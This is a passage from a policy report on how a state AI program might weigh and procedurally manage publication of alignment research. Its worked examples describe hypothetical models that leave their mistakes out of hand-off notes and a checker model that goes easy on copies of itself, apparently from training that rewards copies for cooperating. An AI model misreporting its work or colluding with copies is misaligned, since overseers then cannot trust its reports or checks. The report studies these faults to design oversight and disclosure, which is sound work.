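The benefits and drawbacks of publishing change as a program reveals more. Suppose, for example, that a program's model works on tasks that last for days. When it runs out of memory, it writes notes so that a fresh copy can continue. Staff discover that it leaves its mistakes out of the notes, so later copies build on faulty work.

One alignment technique rewards a model for writing notes that help expose its own mistakes. A fresh copy of the model uses the notes to try to find and repair any mistakes, and the first copy gets a higher reward if the repair succeeds. The model starts to admit its mistakes. It also finishes more long tasks, because errors no longer pile up, so publishing the safety method would also reveal a capability secret.

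In this hypothetical example, the program is 52 weeks ahead of its closest rival, and 40 outside developers are building systems that write such notes. The table extends the layers of information used earlier for weapon locks. Its figures are invented. They are totals for each version, and each version includes everything in the versions above it.

| Version | What the program publishes | Developers who fix the fault within six months | Weeks of lead lost |
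|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can leave their mistakes out of their notes | 6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | A test that plants a mistake and checks whether the notes mention it | 18 | 0.5 |
| 3 | The principle of the fix: reward notes that help a fresh copy repair the work | 28 | 3 |
| 4 | A working version for an open-weight model, with code and data | 34 | 4 |
| 5 | Full details of how the program trained its own model | 36 | 12 |

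Adding the test helps 12 more developers and shortens the lead over the rival by less than half a week. Adding the full training details helps only two more, because most developers can already fix the fault with the open-weight version, and it shortens the lead by eight weeks, because the rival learns much more than the fix.

The choice between the middle versions is less obvious. Publishing the principle shortens the lead by 2.5 weeks because a strong rival can start using it at once. Publishing the open-weight code shortens it by only one more week, since that rival could have written its own, but lets six weaker teams fix the fault. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone predicts this pattern. Going from Version 2 to Version 4 helps 16 developers and shortens the lead by 3.5 weeks, or about a day and a half per developer. An official willing to give up that much lead for each developer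 should publish Version 4, and otherwise should stop at Version 2. With these figures, Version 3 is never the best choice.

Other assumptions would change the answer. If there were a 50% chance that the rival already knew everything in the paper, the expected loss from publishing each version would halve, and Version 4 would be worth publishing at about three-quarters of a day per developer. If the fix made the model slightly worse at its work, as several of the methods from Chen and colleagues did, the rival would gain almost nothing from Versions 3 and 4, and the program should publish both the principle and the code. If no open-weight model could write notes good enough to show the fault, Version 4 would not exist, and the official would have to choose between the principle and the test.

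Officials would also need to keep a running total of the lead lost through publication. Suppose that the program, like the developer in Bostrom's example, will need six months at the end to make its system controllable. Publishing one finding as Version 4 would leave it 48 weeks ahead, which is enough time. If it published ten similar findings this way and the losses added up, it would be only 12 weeks ahead and could not finish the work before its rival caught up. Publishing ten findings as Version 2 would shorten the lead by five weeks in total.

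## Release procedures proposed for a state AI program

Officials in a state AI program could carefully weigh the risks and benefits of publishing a safety paper and still never release it, because nothing would force them to decide. A release procedure would give them a deadline and let someone else overrule a refusal. Several recent proposals contain useful parts of such a procedure, though most include them for other purposes.

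### Scrutiny inside a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the US government could make its own AGI project safer. She recommends seven features, based partly on interviews with experts, and four of them bear on outside scrutiny:

- Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block the training of larger models. Its model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members, no more than three of them from one party.
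- A specialized inspector general would audit the project. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, without any parts that could threaten national security.
- A separate team, perhaps in an Energy Department laboratory, would develop ways to verify treaties on AI. Its members would need less stringent clearances and could work with foreign researchers.
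- Staff could take a safety dispute to a panel of three people from outside their chain of command. A surrogate could argue the case so that the objector stayed anonymous.

Under most of the procedures Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, bad news would go to people who already had clearances. She proposes no rule for publishing alignment research, and the board would decide only whether to train a model. A finding that just missed one of the inspector general's reports could take eight months to reach the public, six for the next report and two more for its release. She does want the government to tell China if the project paused because of an imminent catastrophe, and ideally to provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability.

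### Public alignment and private capabilities

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that states publish their alignment code, training procedures, evaluations and red-teaming results while keeping capabilities secret. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If it publishes the method instead of classifying it, its rivals' systems become safer, and the United States keeps its lead because the method does not help anyone train a larger model.

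The post predicts that agencies will resist, so it proposes a legal mandate, an independent authority similar to NIST to decide what counts as alignment, and compulsory disclosure of failures. It also argues that openness would help recruitment because researchers prefer to publish.

The post's claim that publication "costs nothing strategically" is too strong, as InstructGPT showed. The post concedes that some methods improve both alignment and capability, and suggests redacting the details that would help a rival. But it also requires third parties to reproduce results before a system is deployed, which may be impossible with a redacted method. The plan works well for tests and monitors, but much less well for the training procedures it also proposes to publish.

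### Public thresholds with classified tests

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) discusses the government's review of companies' models under Executive Order 14409. An export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer, and roughly 100 organizations had early access to models under unpublished criteria.

She accepts that some tests should be secret, but argues that the thresholds for review should be public. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades. The government published the key lengths that triggered its rules and kept its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without seeing the tests. An AI program could similarly publish its criteria for withholding a paper without revealing the secrets those criteria protect.

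De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which release is the default, a written reason for every decision, a right of appeal to another authority, and annual statistics. Applying her rules to research findings is an extrapolation. A company already has the model it wants to release, but a program that publishes a secret by mistake gives it to everyone.

Other proposals leave the question open or would make publication harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the choice of safety measures for a US national project as a question for further research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research outside government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 percent of the votes in a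 multinational project. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The proposal's examples of major decisions do not include publishing safety research, so the United States could presumably decide that alone.

### A guide that presumes release

A classification guide could presume that safety findings are releasable, so that a reviewer would need a specific reason to withhold one. The Atomic Energy Commission did something similar in 1948, when it let laboratory directors release reports in fields unlikely to contain secrets. An AI program's guide might contain entries like these:

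| Finding | Presumed releasable | Needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure report | What the model did and how often | The training step that caused it |
| Test | The method and the scores | Questions that a model could memorize |
| Probe | The method and a version for an open-weight model | Parameters for the program's own model |
| Training method | The fault it corrects | How it works |
| Safety case | The main claims and known weaknesses | Evidence that describes the system's design |

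The guide could fail because people disagree about what belongs in each column. A team that wanted to publish might describe a capability method as a safety method, and a cautious official might do the reverse. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes an independent authority that would settle these disputes. However, NIST's testing unit stopped publishing in June 2026 because officials told it to, so an authority inside the executive branch would need legal protection from such orders.

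Classification guides also go out of date. Agencies had more than two thousand when President Obama signed the current order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Executive Order*. The order requires agencies to review their guides periodically with subject experts and publish an unclassified summary of the results. An AI program would probably need to do this every few months.

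### A deadline with release by default

A paper could become public automatically if reviewers miss a deadline. Obama's order has a similar default for old records. When the National Declassification Center refers a record to an agency because the record may contain that agency's secrets, the agency normally has a year to decide. If it doesn't, its information in the record is declassified.

De Mooy's fixed list of outcomes for models would also suit papers. By the deadline, a reviewer would have to choose to publish the paper, publish it with cuts, share it with cleared outsiders, delay it until a stated date, or withhold it under a named entry in the guide.

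Overworked reviewers might let secrets out or refuse papers without reading them. Suppose 60 papers arrive each month and reviewers can read only 50. If one paper in 40 contains a capability secret, releasing the other ten unread each month would let out about three secrets a year. If the reviewers refuse those ten instead, they meet the deadline but defeat its purpose. Limiting default release to material that the guide presumes releasable, and sending everything else to an appeal board, would reduce both problems.

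### An appeal board

An appeal board would let somebody outside the program overrule a refusal. The existing interagency panel has often done this. In its earlier years, it decided on 1,195 documents and declassified information in most cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*.

The ordinary timetable for challenging a classification is too slow for AI research. According to ISOO, an agency should answer a challenge within 60 days, and the challenger can go to the panel if there is no answer after 120. The CIA's version, in the eCFR, counts business days, so 120 days is nearly six months. ISOO said in August 2026 that its staff would try to reduce the panel's backlog by looking for appeals where one ruling could settle several others. An AI board could also settle several cases with one ruling, for example that the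 failure rates of monitors are generally releasable.

A board also depends on people to file appeals. A core group of researchers and historians filed most of the public's declassification appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). An AI board would rely mostly on appeals from the papers' authors. The surrogate that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for safety disputes could file these appeals without naming the authors. The board would also need explicit power over manuscripts in prepublication review, because the current challenge procedure excludes them.

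### Cleared outsiders who publish a summary

Some findings would stay secret even with a good board. A panel of cleared outside researchers could read them and publish an unclassified judgment of the program's safety work. The National Academies' cryptography panel did this in 1996, after most of its members had seen the secret material. Kokotajlo's compromise would give many more scientists access, but the panel could read evidence the program would never show to thousands of people.

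The members would need to know the subject. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting members from independent safety organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI.

The program might control what the panel sees. Under Obama's order, an agency head can limit inspection of an especially sensitive program to the director of the government's secrecy oversight office. A law would have to give the panel a right to documents and staff. Otherwise, the panel might approve a safety case without seeing the experiment that contradicted it.

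Panel members would also probably have to submit later papers on related subjects for prepublication review, which could discourage the best critics from joining. In their summary, they could tell other researchers that an argument was weak, but often not how to repair it.

### A parallel team on open-weight models

A program could also fund a team with no access to its secrets. The program would send questions, such as whether models hide mistakes from their successors, to the team, which would study them in open-weight models and publish the answers. The verification project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is a precedent for putting less sensitive work outside the core. Hostile states have also worked together on verification before, as in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a nuclear test treaty.

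*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests collecting detailed lists of open problems from leading alignment researchers. The parallel team could also pass these lists to the program, whose staff might already know that an approach fails on larger models.

The team would face the same limits as the program's own open-weight experiments. Some faults would not appear in any model the team could use, and its questions would reveal the program's concerns. Mixing those questions with others from outside researchers would make the concerns harder to infer. The program might also use the team as an excuse to publish nothing about its own model.

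### A duty to report what was withheld

The last mechanism would require the program to publish an account of the papers it withheld and its reasons. This builds on De Mooy's proposal for annual statistics and a public log of waivers and extensions. Under her proposal, a reviewing authority that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would require Congress to reauthorize the process.

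The figures must include every study, or they will be as hard to interpret as the government's count of disclosed software flaws. If the program registered each study at the start, its annual report might list 120 registered studies: 70 published, 25 withheld, five abandoned and 20 unfinished. Outsiders could check that the numbers added up and ask the inspector general about the five abandoned studies.

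Readers could not tell from the numbers alone whether the 25 withheld papers were trivial or alarming, and officials could give the same vague reason for each one. The report should therefore give each paper's broad subject and its entry in the guide, with a fuller explanation in a classified annex for Congress. It should also cover failed remedies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent, and a program that published only its successes would encourage that complacency.

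### Reviewers take the blame for leaks

One objection to all six mechanisms is that a reviewer who releases a secret may lose their job, while one who withholds a useful warning will probably never hear about it. The written rules are more balanced. Obama's order allows the same administrative sanctions for improper classification as for leaks, including suspension and removal. Officials who show a pattern of error must also lose their power to classify, but both penalties depend on someone noticing the error.

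A simple model explains how an appeal board could help. Let p be the chance that a paper contains a damaging secret, L the cost to the reviewer if it does, and R the cost of refusing to release it. A reviewer who cares only about their own career will release the paper if:

p × L < R

If refusing a paper places no burden on the reviewer, R is zero and the reviewer refuses every paper that carries any risk. Suppose instead that L is 100 and R is 2 on average, because the reviewer has to write reasons for each refusal and risks an embarrassing reversal. The reviewer will then release papers with less than a 2 percent chance of containing a secret. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that even a modest burden could lead the reviewer to release the safest papers.

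A statute could partly solve this problem by requiring written reasons and protecting reviewers who release a paper in good faith, but a manager could still quietly promote the most cautious reviewers.

### Harmless papers can reveal a secret together

Reviewers might correctly approve two papers that together reveal a secret. Suppose one paper describes a probe that reads 12,000 numbers from each layer of the program's model. A year later, another reports that signs of deception are strongest in layer 144 of 160. In a standard transformer, the number of parameters is roughly:

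12 × layers × width²

Here each layer is 12,000 numbers wide, so a rival can estimate that the model has about 276 billion parameters, even though neither paper states its size.

Like the nuclear regulations, Obama's order lets officials classify some collections of unclassified facts. Officials could use this power to keep the program from publishing a review that brings the two numbers together, but rivals can combine the numbers themselves. Checking every combination also quickly becomes impractical, since fifty published papers make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

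A better approach would be to keep a list of the quantities the program most wants to hide, such as its model's size, training data and computing power. Reviewers would record what each paper reveals about them and check whether a new paper, combined with earlier ones, would let a reader calculate any of them. In this example, the author could write that the signs are strongest nine-tenths of the way through the network. Other researchers would lose very little, and the rival could not work out the number of layers.

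The risk that a paper could reveal a secret when combined with earlier papers is a good reason to edit papers, but not to withhold them all. Otherwise, officials could block any paper by claiming that it might be dangerous in some unknown combination. They should have to tell the appeal board which earlier papers they mean and what secret the combination would reveal. A statute could require that explanation, but finding dangerous combinations would still take technical work.

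### A president can rewrite an executive order

Presidents have repeatedly changed the classification rules. George W. Bush's *Executive Order 13292* amended Clinton's order in March 2003. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Bush administration gave the intelligence community a veto over the appeals panel's declassification decisions, and Obama's 2009 order removed it. If a release procedure for AI research depended on an executive order, a president could end it when the findings were most awkward.

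A statute would largely solve this problem. Congress could set the deadlines, create the board and require the annual report, and a president could not repeal any of them alone. Congress would have to pass the law early. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* raises the concern that democratic institutions may not act before national security exemptions become entrenched.

A president could still leave seats on the board empty or claim a constitutional right to keep a particular finding secret. Under Obama's order, the existing panel helps the president use his "constitutional and discretionary authority" over national security. A law that let the president overrule the board, but only in writing and with notice to Congress, would be easier to defend in court. It would also create a record of each override.

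### One paper from draft to publication

None of the proposals combines all six mechanisms. The procedure below is original to this report, and its deadlines are illustrative. It assumes that Congress has passed the necessary law.

Suppose the program uses one copy of its model to check another copy's work. Staff find that the checker misses 30 percent of planted faults in work from a copy of itself, but only 8 percent in work from a different model. Their draft describes the test, traces the higher miss rate to a training step that rewards copies for cooperating, and reports that signs of deception are strongest in layer 144 of 160. The program registered the study when the study began.

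| Days | Step | Days allotted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | An officer sorts the draft under the guide | 3 |
| 4–30 | Reviewers check it for secrets, alone and in combination with earlier papers | 27 |
| 31–37 | The authors or their surrogate file an appeal | 7 |
| 38–58 | The board decides | 21 |
| 59–65 | The president may overrule the board in writing | 7 |
| 66–70 | The authors prepare the final version and publish it | 5 |

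On day 2, the officer finds that the guide treats the failure and the test as releasable by default. The training step needs a decision, so the authors move it to a classified addendum. The program also asks the parallel team whether AI checkers are more lenient towards copies of themselves. If the team finds the same fault in an open-weight model, it can publish the result without waiting for the program's paper.

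During the main review, someone notices that the layer number would reveal the model's size, so the authors replace it with a fraction. On day 30, a reviewer approves everything except the 30 percent figure, which might encourage attackers. If the reviewer had missed the deadline, the parts presumed releasable would have gone straight to the final step and been published by day 35.

The surrogate appeals on day 35. The board orders publication of the figure, reasoning that developers need to know how serious the fault is and that attackers could measure it in other models anyway. The president does not object, and the paper appears on day 70. It comes with a short statement from the cleared panel, which has read the addendum and says the missing training details do not weaken the main result. If the board had upheld the refusal, the program would have published the rest of the paper and listed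 the omission in its annual report.

Seventy days might be too long to wait if a company were about to have copies of one model check each other in a chemical plant. Obama's order allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. The program could use this power to warn the company on the first day, though the information would stay classified and other companies might not hear about it until publication.

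The board would need enough members and staff to meet its 21-day deadline. If the program wrote 300 papers a year and a tenth of them led to appeals, the board would have about two cases open at a time. If half did, it would have about nine, and it could soon build up a backlog like the existing panel's. A board that fell behind could ask for a clearer guide, since many appeals about the same kind of finding would suggest that the guide had put it in the wrong column.
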